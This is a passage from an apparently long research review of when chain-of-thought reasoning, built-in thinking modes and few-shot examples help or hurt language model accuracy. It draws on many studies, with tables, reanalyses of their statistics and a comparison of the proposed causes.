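- Bagging of cues collects separate fragments of reasoning, each with a tentative label, and combines the labels.
- Tree of thoughts explores several branches of reasoning and keeps the most promising.
- Graph of thoughts also lets branches merge.

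The table shows the change from direct answering for the five large models, in points of macro-F1 averaged over the five datasets:

| Strategy | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi K2 | Qwen3-Max | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | +3.6 | −0.2 | −1.4 | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| Self-consistency | +2.9 | +0.4 | −0.7 | +0.7 | +1.9 | +1.0 |
| Long chain of thought | +5.0 | +1.7 | −0.8 | +4.4 | −1.0 | +1.9 |
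| Bagging of cues | +3.5 | −0.8 | −2.4 | +3.2 | −0.5 | +0.6 |
| Graph of thoughts | +2.4 | +1.4 | −3.8 | −0.7 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Tree of thoughts | −6.4 | +0.7 | −3.8 | −4.0 | −5.3 | −3.8 |

Chain of thought raised large models' scores by an average of half a point, less than the 1 to 3% that Guo and colleagues describe as typical for chain of thought and self-consistency. Scores fell in 10 of the 25 combinations of model and dataset, and without DeepSeek-V3.2 the average change would be negative.

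Gemini's column is not a clean comparison either. The published efficiency figures imply that it used about 370 tokens for each TREC question under "direct answering", while Kimi K2 used about 14. The questions average under eight words and the answer is a single label, so Gemini was probably already reasoning. The average gain from chain of thought is about 1 point without Gemini, and 0.1 points without both Gemini and DeepSeek.

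Differences this small are also hard to measure. The researchers planned five runs of each combination, but repeated runs only average out randomness in the model's output. The choice of test questions adds a standard error of about 1.5 points to a score near 88% on TREC's 500 questions. The scores for GPT-5.2 under self-consistency, tree of thoughts and graph of thoughts show no variation on any dataset. Since the researchers sampled outputs with a lot of randomness, those scores probably come from single runs.

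The losses from tree of thoughts are too large to be noise. On news topics, it lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 81.5 to 65.4. In one example, direct answering correctly placed a story about an Indian state introducing wireless broadband under science and technology, but tree of thoughts moved it to world news. Exploring more interpretations gives a model more chances to switch away from an obvious answer.

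Reasoning also uses many more tokens than direct answering. For GPT-5.2, chain of thought used about twice as many, long chain of thought nearly 4 times as many, self-consistency 13 times, and tree and graph of thoughts 17 to 18 times. Across the models, many strategies used 10 to 100 times as many. Long chain of thought gave GPT-5.2 its best average score, even though self-consistency and tree and graph of thoughts used more tokens.

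Most of the benefit came on the irony and sarcasm datasets. Long chain of thought raised the large models' scores on those two by 3.8 points on average, compared with 0.6 on the other three. Guo and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps with implied meaning.

The small models suggest another explanation. These are their accuracies on iSarcasmEval:

| Model | Direct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
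| Gemma-3-4B | 28.6% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.1% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 55.5% | 55.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.5% | 56.2% |

The average gain is about 7 points, but none of the four models changed by close to that amount. With two labels, random guessing would score 50%, so Gemma and Qwen must have been choosing one label far too often. With chain of thought, all four models scored between 50% and 59%, regardless of where they had started. Chain of thought seems to have changed how readily each model used the sarcasm label more than it improved their understanding of sarcasm. Whether it helps or hurts appears to depend on the bias it replaces.

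### Examples compared with reasoning

Guo and colleagues also repeated direct answering and chain of thought with four examples in the prompt. This makes a two-by-two comparison, with reasoning in place of the rule. The macro-F1 scores for Qwen3-8B are:

| Dataset | Direct | Direct, 4 examples | Chain of thought | Chain of thought, 4 examples | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 78.28 | 86.04 | 83.92 | 84.99 | −6.7 |
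| TREC | 81.82 | 78.33 | 75.96 | 85.92 | +13.5 |
| SST-2 | 92.94 | 93.81 | 90.62 | 92.77 | +1.3 |
| SemEval-2018 | 44.02 | 60.65 | 66.07 | 78.17 | −4.5 |
| iSarcasmEval | 31.97 | 42.30 | 52.99 | 63.13 | −0.2 |

On AG News, the four examples added 7.75 points to direct answering but only 1.07 to chain of thought. Chain of thought raised the score by 5.64 points without examples and lowered it by 1.05 with them. Examples and reasoning were therefore substitutes on this task. Direct answering with examples scored highest and used a fraction of the compute that reasoning did.

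The reverse happened on TREC. Examples alone lowered the direct score by 3.49 points and chain of thought alone lowered it by 5.86, but together they raised it by 4.10. Guo and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted to the examples when it answered directly. On sarcasm, the two gains were additive. How examples and reasoning combine therefore varied across the five classification tasks, even for one model.

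For GPT-5.2, the examples raised direct-answering scores by about 1 point or less on every dataset. They raised chain-of-thought scores by around 3 points on irony and sarcasm, so a strong model can still gain from examples when it reasons.

The same contrast between examples and reasoning appears in a much larger comparison of medical records. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages, including diagnosis, billing codes and finding symptoms in doctors' notes. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the average score of 82 models. The other 13 gained at most 2.2 points. Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *BRIDGE*, ran the same models and tasks with five randomly chosen examples and no request to reason, and 91 of the 95 models improved:

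| Model | Direct | Chain of thought | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.8 | 43.3 | 53.4 |
| GPT-4o | 44.2 | 40.7 | 52.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.2 | 42.1 | 51.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43.8 | 40.5 | 55.5 |

These scores average several measures, including accuracy and word overlap. Many of the tasks require an exact output format that reasoning can't supply, so part of the gain from examples probably comes from showing that format. Format may also explain part of the loss from reasoning. For one analysis, the researchers kept only models that gave a valid response more than 90% of the time under chain of thought, which implies that others did not.

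The study of clinical chain of thought concludes that more capable models lose less from reasoning, but its results show little sign of this among the better models. When the models are ranked by their direct scores, the top fifth lost 2.4 points on average, the next fifth 2.6 and the middle fifth 2.4. The top models' losses look smaller mainly when expressed as percentages of their higher scores.

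DeepSeek-R1 and several other models in the comparison write a long chain of thought regardless of the prompt. Their results in the "direct" column therefore already include reasoning, and the loss comes from asking for more of it in the reply. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) ran a cleaner test by switching the thinking mode on and off in Qwen3 models that assigned diagnosis codes to German tumour records. Thinking did not raise accuracy and often lowered it, and it made answers more than 100 times slower.

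### An average loss of 11 points

One of the largest reported losses is in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025). A generic is a general statement that allows exceptions, such as "Birds fly". It is reasonable to infer from this and "Tweety is a bird" that Tweety flies, until one learns that Tweety is a penguin. The researchers asked 28 models from 2023 and 2024 yes-or-no questions about such inferences. Their main results cover 15 inference patterns on which experts broadly agree.

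Among models that scored above 75% with direct answers, chain of thought lowered accuracy by 11.1 points on average. Kirkpatrick and Sterken read three models' wrong answers and found that the rationales often treated "Birds fly" as "All birds fly", or applied a standard of strict logical proof where the question required only a reasonable inference.

Results varied widely across the 18 models in the average. Yi Chat 34B and two Llama 2 models lost between 33 and 42 points each. Without those three, the average loss is 5.6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely changed, and the two versions of GPT-4o gained 5 and 17 points.

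Selecting models by their direct scores also exaggerates the loss. A high score may partly reflect a prompt that happened to suit the model, and almost any other prompt would then lower it. The ten models below the cutoff gained 9.2 points on average, and the average change over all 28 was a loss of 3.9. But that overall average includes Code Llama 34B, which rose by 63 points from a direct score of 6%. A model that scores 6% on yes-or-no questions is systematically choosing the wrong answer, so its gain is weak evidence for the value of reasoning.

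Few-shot prompts changed the 18 better models much less, with an average gain of 1.6 points. The range was again wide, from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 16.

### Reading comprehension with thinking on and off

Sprague and colleagues found almost no gain on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Newer models do gain, though by different amounts on different sections. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 ten past tests with their thinking modes on and off. The tests contained 633 questions on logical reasoning and 404 on reading comprehension:

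| Model and section | Thinking off | Thinking on | Right only with thinking | Right only without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, logic | 95.3% | 99.1% | 26 | 2 |
| GPT-5, reading | 95.8% | 98.5% | 12 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4, logic | 94.0% | 97.9% | 28 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4, reading | 97.5% | 97.8% | 5 | 4 |

Ku concludes that thinking helps logical inference more than comprehension, but almost all the evidence for this comes from Claude. GPT-5's gains on the two sections differ by only about 1 point, which could easily be chance. Gains measured in points also understate the effect when scores are this close to 100%. For example, GPT-5's gain on reading removed nearly two-thirds of its errors.

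Thinking changed Claude's overall score on reading by close to zero, but it corrected five wrong answers and made four right answers wrong. An average change near zero can mean that reasoning has no effect or that it helps and hurts about equally often. Only a count of the changed answers distinguishes the two, and most of the large comparisons report only averages.

The models may not always have answered directly in the "off" condition. The scores with thinking on match those for a prompt that asked for the answer but did not forbid an explanation. If Ku used the same prompt with thinking off, the models could still have reasoned in their visible replies, and the table would then understate the benefit of reasoning.

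Prompting these models to reason made no useful difference when they were already thinking. GPT-5 scored 98.8% with the simple prompt, 98.6% when told to analyse the premises and eliminate each wrong option, and 98.6% when told to reply with only a letter.

Thinking helps far more with other kinds of reading. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), a model had to find the record at a given position in a long text, or count the records in a category. Thinking raised a Qwen model from 13% to 98% at finding records and from 32% to 96% at counting them. A Gemma model improved from 26% to 78% at finding and from 30% to 62% at counting. Both tasks require a model to keep a running tally, which is where Sprague and colleagues found that chain of thought helps.

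Thinking also helps when the evidence is scattered. *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (2026) feeds models a long text in pieces and asks questions as the facts change. Thinking helped most, by 15.4%, on questions that require connecting several facts from different places. Reading comprehension therefore includes some tasks where thinking barely helps and others that current models can hardly do without it.

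Comparing the same model with thinking on and off can overstate the benefit of thinking if training the model to think has weakened its direct answers. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) found limited evidence that thinking significantly harms the accuracy of Qwen3 models. But with thinking off, these models did clearly worse on questions with numerical answers than older Qwen2.5 models of similar or smaller size. On such questions, some of the apparent gain from thinking may only make up for weakened direct answering.

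## Experiments on why rationales lower accuracy

The large comparisons report average scores, which show which tasks lose accuracy when a model reasons first, but not why. Sometimes the rationale is false, as many of InstructGPT's were, or imitates a style that doesn't suit the model. Researchers have proposed four other causes. A rationale separates the examples from the answer, and it may replace a pattern the model had picked up implicitly. Some judgments may get worse when a model has to put them into words. Reasoning may draw attention away from the rules in the prompt. And an explanation may help more as a general rule than as part of one example.

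### Text between the examples and the answer

In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on tasks whose rule has to be inferred from the examples. One prompt pairs the input [43, 47, 41, 83, 0, 22] with the output [22], and [20, 89, 0, 53, 73] with [53, 73]. The hidden rule is to keep whatever follows the first zero. The nine datasets also include puzzles on grids of symbols and translation into invented languages, with 2 to 14 examples in each prompt.

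Across 16 models, the newest from early 2025, direct answering averaged about 30% accuracy and chain of thought about 25%. More elaborate reasoning did worse, with tree of thoughts at about 20%. The loss was largest on symbolic puzzles. On one set of small grids, chain of thought lowered the average from 17.1% to 10.4% and DeepSeek-V3's score from 27.5% to 15.4%. The examples contained no rationales in either condition, so the loss must come from the reasoning the models wrote themselves.

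On the two datasets where the researchers varied the number of examples from 3 to 15, the gap between direct and reasoned answers widened with more examples. Extra examples helped direct answers more, so examples and reasoning interacted negatively.

Zheng and colleagues had six models write irrelevant text before answering, to separate the effect of a rationale's content from the effect of its length. The models recited one to eight Shakespeare sonnets, at about 150 tokens each, or counted down to one from a number between 50 and 400. Accuracy generally fell as the filler got longer. A sonnet can't mislead a model about a number pattern, so this is good evidence that the interruption itself lowers accuracy. But on two of the three datasets, filler lowered accuracy less than a real chain of thought did, even when the filler was longer, so the content of the reasoning must lower accuracy too.

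In another test, the researchers took each model's rationale, removed its conclusion and placed it before the examples, so that it no longer separated them from the answer. Accuracy rose substantially but stayed below direct answering. This test isolates the effect of distance less well than the sonnets do, because moving a rationale to the front also makes it easier to override. The examples that contradict it now come later, and models tend to give more weight to later evidence in a prompt.

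### Wrong rules and right answers

Models of this period were poor at stating the pattern. On two datasets, Zheng and colleagues asked models to find the rule and, separately, to apply the correct rule given in the prompt. The models were consistently better at applying rules than at finding them. On MiniSCAN, one of the invented languages, they succeeded at both tasks on only 5.3% of items, yet their chain-of-thought answers were right on 16.7%.

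Some correct answers came with incorrect rules. Given the list [18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93] in the puzzle about zeros, Llama 3.1 405B wrote that the rule was to keep each number that follows a larger one. The program it wrote for this rule would give [89, 21, 53, 40], but the model then gave the correct answer, [53, 40, 93]. It had evidently picked up the pattern without stating it correctly in its rationale.

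The researchers conclude that many chain-of-thought answers are right despite bad reasoning because the model also uses the implicit process that produces direct answers. Among correct chain-of-thought answers, cases where the direct answer was right and the stated rule wrong outnumbered the reverse by 7.5 to 1 on the list puzzles and by 3.6 to 1 on MiniSCAN. These ratios are weaker evidence than they look, because the direct answers and the stated rules come from separate runs. If models are better at answering directly than at stating rules, the first kind of case will be more common whether or not the implicit process makes up for bad reasoning.

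A reasoning-trained model can propose a pattern, check it against the examples and revise it. On three of the datasets, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8% accuracy, compared with 26.5% for direct answers from DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. R1 did better on both symbolic datasets but worse on the language dataset (24.0% against 30.8%). Two smaller reasoning models, o1-mini and QwQ-32B, scored below all four models that answered directly. Better rule-finding thus removed the average loss for the strongest reasoning model, but the reasoning models used about 40 times as many output tokens.

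### Judgments that are hard to put into words

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) started from psychology experiments in which people do worse when they think in words. The researchers predicted that models would also do worse only if the limitation that causes the effect in people applied to models too. Three tasks met this condition.

In one, the model saw 15 strings of letters generated by a hidden grammar and had to say whether a new string belonged with them. In another, it saw a face and had to find the same person among five candidates who all fitted the same description. The third task was to learn labels for ten vehicles by going through the list repeatedly, with feedback after each guess. One feature matched the label for 80% of the vehicles, and each vehicle also had a unique color, so memorizing the colors solved the task. For the vehicles, the table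 gives the average number of passes through the list, so lower is better ("CoT" is chain of thought):

| Task | GPT-4o, direct | CoT | Claude 3 Opus, direct | CoT | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct | CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter strings | 87.5% | 64.4% | 70.7% | 62.7% | 65.9% | 67.7% |
| Faces | 64.0% | 51.2% | 44.0% | 29.6% | 97.8% | 94.8% |
| Vehicles (passes) | 2.9 | 12.5 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 2.3 | 6.4 |

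The largest drop that Liu and colleagues report is 36.3 points on the letter strings, from 94.0% for GPT-4o to 57.7% for o1-preview on a subset of the problems. Because this compares two different models, the 23-point drop within GPT-4o is better evidence.

On the vehicles, GPT-4o with chain of thought stopped improving at about eight correct labels out of ten, even though its context already contained the right label for every vehicle. Relying on the feature that predicts the label 80% of the time would give the same score.

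The researchers expected no harm on three other tasks, because the human limitation did not apply to models or because models already did badly without reasoning. The results mostly matched this prediction. Chain of thought raised GPT-4o's score at spotting contradictions from 53% to 94% on one set of sentences, did not significantly change accuracy at judging when tilted cups would spill, and mostly helped with choosing an apartment from a long list of features. But Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 4 to 8 points at spotting contradictions on the two larger sets of sentences.

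The losses are well established, but the experiments don't show that putting a judgment into words causes them. A color is easy to name, so a preference for simple rules over exceptions better explains the vehicle result. The letter strings resemble the puzzles in *The Curse of CoT*, and distance or a wrong stated rule could explain that loss too. The face result is the best case for the theory, since it is hard to use words to tell apart people who share a description, but the experiment would still need a filler condition, such as writing a sonnet before the answer, to separate the effect of poor description from that of interruption.

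### Checks on newer models

Ma and Xu (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, compared GPT-4o with o3-mini, a reasoning model, on artificial languages, and neither did better on every task. After reading short passages in which most made-up nouns formed their plural with "-ka", o3-mini used this ending for new nouns 76% of the time, close to its frequency in the text, while GPT-4o used it only 42% of the time. When judging whether new sentences were grammatical, o3-mini rejected nearly everything, while GPT-4o accepted about 60% of the correct sentences and none of the incorrect ones. Half of the test sentences were grammatical, so accuracy was about 50% for o3-mini and 80% for GPT-4o.

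The reasoning model, o3-mini, again did worse on the second task, which is the closer match to the letter strings. Its explanations often describe comparing each sentence with the ones it had seen and rejecting any that didn't match exactly, which suggests why it did worse. The two models also differ in many ways besides reasoning.

A broader version of the theory is that reasoning suppresses whatever a model has learned from the statistics of language. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this with word associations, such as whether a model pairs career words with men's names. On a scale where 0 is unbiased and 1 is fully stereotyped, turning on reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.1's average from 0.59 to 0.18 but barely changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

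Reasoning reduced bias but did not weaken neutral associations, such as the one between the word "cause" and bad things like damage. "Cause" has no strong meaning of its own but usually appears with such things. If reasoning disrupted learned associations in general, it should have weakened neutral ones too. The drop in bias therefore probably depends on how models learned to treat stereotypes.

Other recent results show losses without identifying the cause. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that extended thinking helped on commonsense questions about social intent but hurt on some questions about everyday physics, where the model's first answer was sometimes right. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), longer reasoning was associated with more failures on questions about what other people believe. Harder questions could explain this correlation, since they also tend to produce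 longer reasoning, but limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the failures.

### Attention to the rule

A chain of thought can also make a model break rules that the prompt states outright. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu et al., 2025) tested this on IFEval and on ComplexBench, whose instructions combine several dependent constraints. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered scores for 13 of 14 models on IFEval and for all 14 on ComplexBench. On IFEval, Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%.

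The researchers read through the cases where reasoning changed the result. Reasoning helped models produce valid JSON or use a rare letter a set number of times. It hurt when a model planned the content and forgot a simple limit, or added something helpful that broke a rule, such as an English translation in a reply that had to be entirely in another language.

To measure whether the model was losing track of the rules, Li and colleagues marked the set C of prompt tokens that state the constraints. At each step of writing, a model gives every earlier token j an attention weight aⱼ. Constraint attention at one layer is the average weight on the marked tokens:

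α = (1/|C|) Σ aⱼ, summed over the tokens j in C

Average attention to the constraints over the tokens of the final answer was usually lower in runs with reasoning than in runs without it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the drop was larger on prompts where reasoning had hurt than on those where it had helped.

A drop in attention to the constraints proves little by itself, because attention weights at each step sum to 1 over all the text so far. A few hundred tokens of reasoning will therefore take some attention from everything else, whether or not they distract the model. The difference between prompts that reasoning helped and prompts it hurt is more informative, especially since the length of the reasoning did not predict compliance. But this is still only a correlation. To show that the drop causes models to break the constraints, an experiment would have to restore the attention and check whether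 the model then complies. Qi and colleagues found that models attended more to the constraints when they got the problem itself wrong, which would fit this explanation if rules and content compete for attention.

Li and colleagues then tried four remedies. These are the IFEval scores, averaged over the 14 models:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 65.2 |
| Chain of thought | 59.6 |
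| Chain of thought, with corrected examples in the prompt | 51.2 |
| Chain of thought, then the model reviews its answer | 63.7 |
| The model decides whether to reason | 58.9 |
| A trained classifier decides whether to reason | 64.5 |

On average, no remedy beat leaving the reasoning out. The classifier came close but needed separate training for each model. Reviewing the answer required a second pass but worked well for some stronger models. DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.3% with review, compared with 85.2% without reasoning.

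The corrected examples are the most relevant to rules and rationales, because each contained an instruction, a repaired chain of thought and an answer that met every constraint. The paper describes the gains as modest, but eight of the 14 models got worse, and Llama 3.1 70B fell from 77.3% to 44.5% on IFEval. The same model gained 6.6 points from examples on ComplexBench, so something about the four IFEval examples probably caused the drop. The model may have copied their constraints into its answers.

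### Exact form and longer answers

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran a cleaner comparison by giving five Qwen3 models the same prompts with thinking mode on and off. Thinking lowered the share of IFEval prompts on which a model met every constraint by only 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, but 10 to 20% of prompts changed between pass and fail.

Thinking raised compliance by 5.3 points on "planning" rules, such as a total word count, and lowered it by 8.5 points on "precision" rules, such as using no commas. Senthil Kumar sorted the rules into these groups partly by how thinking had affected them in Qwen3, so the sorting itself partly produced the split in those models. Four models from Tencent's Hunyuan family provide a better test because their results were not used in the sorting. In these models, thinking raised compliance with planning rules by 11 to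 20 points and lowered compliance with precision rules by 5 to 10 points, although overall scores stayed level or rose.

Much of the loss on precision rules seems to come from longer answers, which give a model more chances to include a forbidden comma. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers with similar lengths, the loss shrank from 8.5 points to about 2. Restricting the comparison this way discarded between 42% and 76% of the pairs, including those that thinking had changed most, so the share of the loss due to length is uncertain.

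The reasoning usually engaged with the rules. Senthil Kumar scored how relevant each chain of thought was to the rule, and this score barely predicted compliance, with correlations of 0.02 for planning rules and −0.05 for precision rules. This is evidence against the idea that models leave the rule out of their reasoning. They could still attend to it less later, while writing the answer, which constraint attention measures.

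A last experiment replaced some of the model's activations from reading the prompt in the failing mode with those from the passing mode. For precision rules, at least one such replacement restored compliance in 52% of cases. Because the replacements came before the model had written any reasoning, part of the harm may come from the switch to thinking mode and not from the chain of thought. But in the cases that could be restored, 78% of the replacements worked, with little difference between layers. These answers may have been close to the boundary between complying and failing, where any small disturbance could change them.

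### Explanations turned into a rule

If explanations do harm partly because they are tied to particular examples, turning them into a general rule should help. *FLEx* (Avsian, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) did this with explanations of a model's own mistakes. The method groups the mistakes by the similarity of the model's activations and picks a typical one from each group. A person explains what went wrong in each, revising the explanation until the model corrects its answer. GPT-4o mini then writes 50 candidate summaries of these explanations, which usually number 4 to 11. The method picks the summary whose effect on the model's activations is most similar to that of the original explanations, and places it at the start of every new prompt.

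The researchers tested 11 Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models on counterfactual questions (CounterBench), school mathematics (GSM8K), and following a rule about how to write the reasoning itself (ReasonIF). The table shows average changes in points from chain of thought without examples:

| Addition to the prompt | CounterBench | GSM8K | ReasonIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of verified explanations | +8.7 | +1.5 | +11.8 |
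| The same explanations, not summarized | +2.2 | −6.0 | −2.3 |
| Summary of unverified explanations | −2.5 | −8.3 | −0.5 |
| Summary of correct solutions | +0.3 | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| One similar solved question | +5.6 | +3.2 | +8.1 |

The first two rows contain the same explanations in different forms, so comparing them is the closest test of the idea. But the comparison favors the summary, which was selected from 50 candidates, while the unsummarized explanations were not selected this way. A summary from the middle of the ranking changed scores by +2.8, −0.6 and +5.8 points. In this fairer comparison, condensing the explanations still gained about 5 points on GSM8K and 8 on ReasonIF, but almost nothing on CounterBench.

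The third row is harder to interpret because people wrote the verified explanations and GPT-4o mini wrote the unverified ones. The difference could come from either who wrote them or the verification.

The solved question in the last row was chosen to resemble the new question and included the model's own correct reasoning, so it was an example with a rationale. It beat the summary on GSM8K but lost to it on the other two benchmarks. A general rule is therefore not always better than an example, and an example with a rationale can help a great deal when it closely matches the question.

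Avsian and colleagues also added the summary to a prompt that already had a similar solved question, which raised scores by only 2.2, 0.1 and 0.0 points. On its own, the summary had added 8.7, 1.5 and 11.8 points, so the interactions are about −6.5, −1.5 and −12 points. Scores on ReasonIF averaged only 55% to begin with, so a ceiling effect can't explain much of the smaller gains. The summary and the solved question must have been correcting many of the same mistakes.

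*FLEx* is indirect evidence about why rationales lower accuracy, because every condition already used chain of thought. Its explanations also describe why an answer was wrong, whereas the rationales in most prompts explain why an answer is right.

### The causes compared

The table splits two of the four proposals, because the experiments support their parts to different degrees.

| Proposed cause | Tasks it predicts will suffer | Strength of the evidence |
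|---|---|---|
| Text separates the examples from the answer | Tasks learned from examples, especially with long rationales | Good: irrelevant filler lowers accuracy by itself |
| A wrong stated pattern replaces an implicit one | Tasks whose rule is hard to infer from the examples | Good for models up to early 2025, weaker for the best reasoning models |
| Words describe the evidence poorly | Recognizing faces and other fine perceptual judgments | Clear losses, but no test that isolates the cause |
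| Reasoning favors simple rules over exceptions | Labels with arbitrary exceptions | Moderate: large effects in three models from 2024 |
| Reasoning draws attention away from stated rules | Prompts with several simple constraints | Weak: a correlation that longer text partly explains |
| Reasoning leads to longer answers | Rules about exact form, such as "no commas" | Moderate: matching for length removes most of the loss |
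| Explanations stay tied to single cases | Prompts that list explained mistakes | Moderate on two benchmarks, close to none on a third |

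## Worked rationales given to models trained to reason

In 2022, most models answered a mathematics problem with just a number unless the prompt got them to reason first. Newer models have trained on so many worked solutions that they usually reason without being shown how, though an example with a rationale can still change how they reason.

### Guidance and distraction

In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much worked rationales still help on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Mathstral, which is specialized for mathematics, and the general models Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All three can write out a solution, but none is a reasoning-trained model in the full sense, with long chains of thought that include checks and second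 attempts.

The prompts contained 1 to 16 randomly chosen examples, and each score is an average of ten runs. The table shows the best score for each kind of prompt:

| Prompt | Mathstral | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| No examples, "Let's think step by step" | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| Human-written rationales | 74.2 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| The model's own rationales | 83.6 | 89.6 | 77.7 |

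Mathstral's score fell by almost 10 points with human-written rationales but barely changed with rationales it wrote itself. Qwen's score fell much less. Pushkin and colleagues give 83.4% as Qwen's best score with human-written rationales, but their results include a score of 87.6%, which is 1 point below its score without examples.

Llama gained 13 points from human-written rationales and just as much from "Let's think step by step", so it needed only to be prompted to reason before answering. It did not always do so on its own. On a problem about mixing two fruit drinks, it began with "16 liters", worked out the correct amount, 15, and then returned to 16. Mathstral solved the same problem in six numbered steps.

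Pushkin and colleagues explain these results as a trade-off between guidance and distraction. Examples guide a model toward working in steps, but they also make it adapt to their style, follow their format and handle text unrelated to the question. If a model already works in steps, the guidance helps little and the distraction remains. Rationales the model wrote itself distract it less because they are already in its style.

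The results fit this account, but Mathstral may instead have copied worse solutions. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model without instruction tuning, found that longer rationales in the examples generally raised scores on a set of competition problems. It also warns that examples can limit how long a model reasons on harder problems. If human-written solutions are shorter than Mathstral's own, imitating them could lower accuracy without distracting the model. A test with human-written rationales of different lengths would help distinguish the two explanations.

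### A format that either a rule or examples can supply

The same experiment contains an unusually clear case of a rule and examples substituting for each other. Solutions in GSM8K end with four hash marks and the answer. Under strict matching, a program looked for that pattern and counted anything else as wrong. Under lenient matching, the researchers asked the model to restate its final answer as a single number. Some prompts also had an instruction about the answer format. These are Qwen's scores with human-written rationales:

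| Examples | Strict, no instruction | Strict, instruction | Lenient, no instruction | Lenient, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 83.3 | 86.9 | 83.4 |
| 2 | 14.7 | 83.4 | 85.8 | 84.0 |
| 4 | 52.8 | 82.5 | 87.6 | 82.8 |
| 8 | 72.9 | 82.5 | 86.4 | 82.7 |
| 16 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 84.5 | 81.3 |

Under strict matching, the instruction added 80.3 points with one example and nothing with 16. With one example as the baseline, the interaction between the instruction and the other 15 examples is 81.1 − 83.3 − 81.1 + 3.0 = −80.3 points. The instruction and the additional examples both conveyed how to write the answer, so once the prompt included one, adding the other didn't raise the score.

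Qwen could already solve the problems, so the rise in its strict scores without the instruction doesn't show that it learned mathematics from the examples. With one example, 96.5% of its answers were in the wrong format. When lenient matching is used to avoid penalizing the format, the score falls slightly as examples are added.

The instruction also lowered Qwen's lenient scores by 2 to 5 points. This resembles Qi and colleagues' finding that an unnecessary constraint can make a model worse at the task itself. The drop may be specific to Qwen, though, since the instruction slightly raised Mathstral's lenient scores and had mixed effects on Llama's.

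### How many examples, and which ones

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found a similar problem in widely used testing software. They prompted the model to reason step by step and put its answer in a box, but the software took the last number in the reply as the answer. Examples seemed to help partly because they led models to put the answer last.

After correcting this for every prompt, Cheng and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing eight examples, including random choice, similarity to the question, and complexity of the solution. Most of the recent models did about as well or better with no examples, both on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. The researchers also varied the number of examples for the 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. The few gains on GSM8K were around 0.2 points, and nearly every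 set of examples lowered the score on MATH.

The older models Llama 2 7B and the original Qwen 7B improved significantly with examples, while Qwen2.5-1.5B, a newer model about a fifth of their size, did best without them. Training therefore seems to matter more than size, although Llama 3.2 1B, a very small recent model, also improved with examples.

Rationales written by DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen2.5-Max generally worked slightly better than the standard ones, but rarely better than a prompt without examples. Replacing half or even all of the words in the examples with "XXX" usually did little harm.

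Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore the examples, but one of their checks is evidence against this. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B got 91 questions wrong both with and without examples, 92 wrong only without them, and 91 wrong only with them. Total accuracy barely changed, but the outcome changed on 183 of 1,319 questions, so the examples evidently affected the model's reasoning.

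### Losses in reasoning-trained models

Daya Guo, Dejian Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1* that few-shot prompting of R1, their reasoning-trained model, "consistently degrades its performance". They recommend instead describing the problem and specifying the output format, which amounts to a prompt with rules and no examples.

*Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir et al., 2026) tested R1 and 13 other models on a very easy task with strange rules. The model reads the commentary on a penalty shootout with five shots per team and decides who won. In some versions a team scores by missing, or the lowest score wins, or the players shoot the net into the ball. The prompts included either no examples or three correctly answered questions under the same rules.

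The examples lowered the average score across the seven sets of rules for 13 of the 14 models. The drop ranged from 0.3 points for GPT-4.1 mini to 38 points for Gemma 2 27B. R1 answered all 700 questions correctly without examples but only 92% with them, and it scored lowest, at 88%, under rules that awarded points for missing the net.

The comparison is flawed because the questions in the few-shot prompts came from the harder half of the original set. That could explain much of the loss for weaker models, but not for R1. If the harder questions alone caused an 8% error rate, R1 should have made about 28 errors without examples, but it made none.

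Albright and colleagues do not say whether the example answers contained reasoning. If the answers gave only the winner, R1 may have copied their short format and counted less carefully. Although the result is good evidence that examples can harm a reasoning-trained model, it is therefore weak evidence that rationales do.

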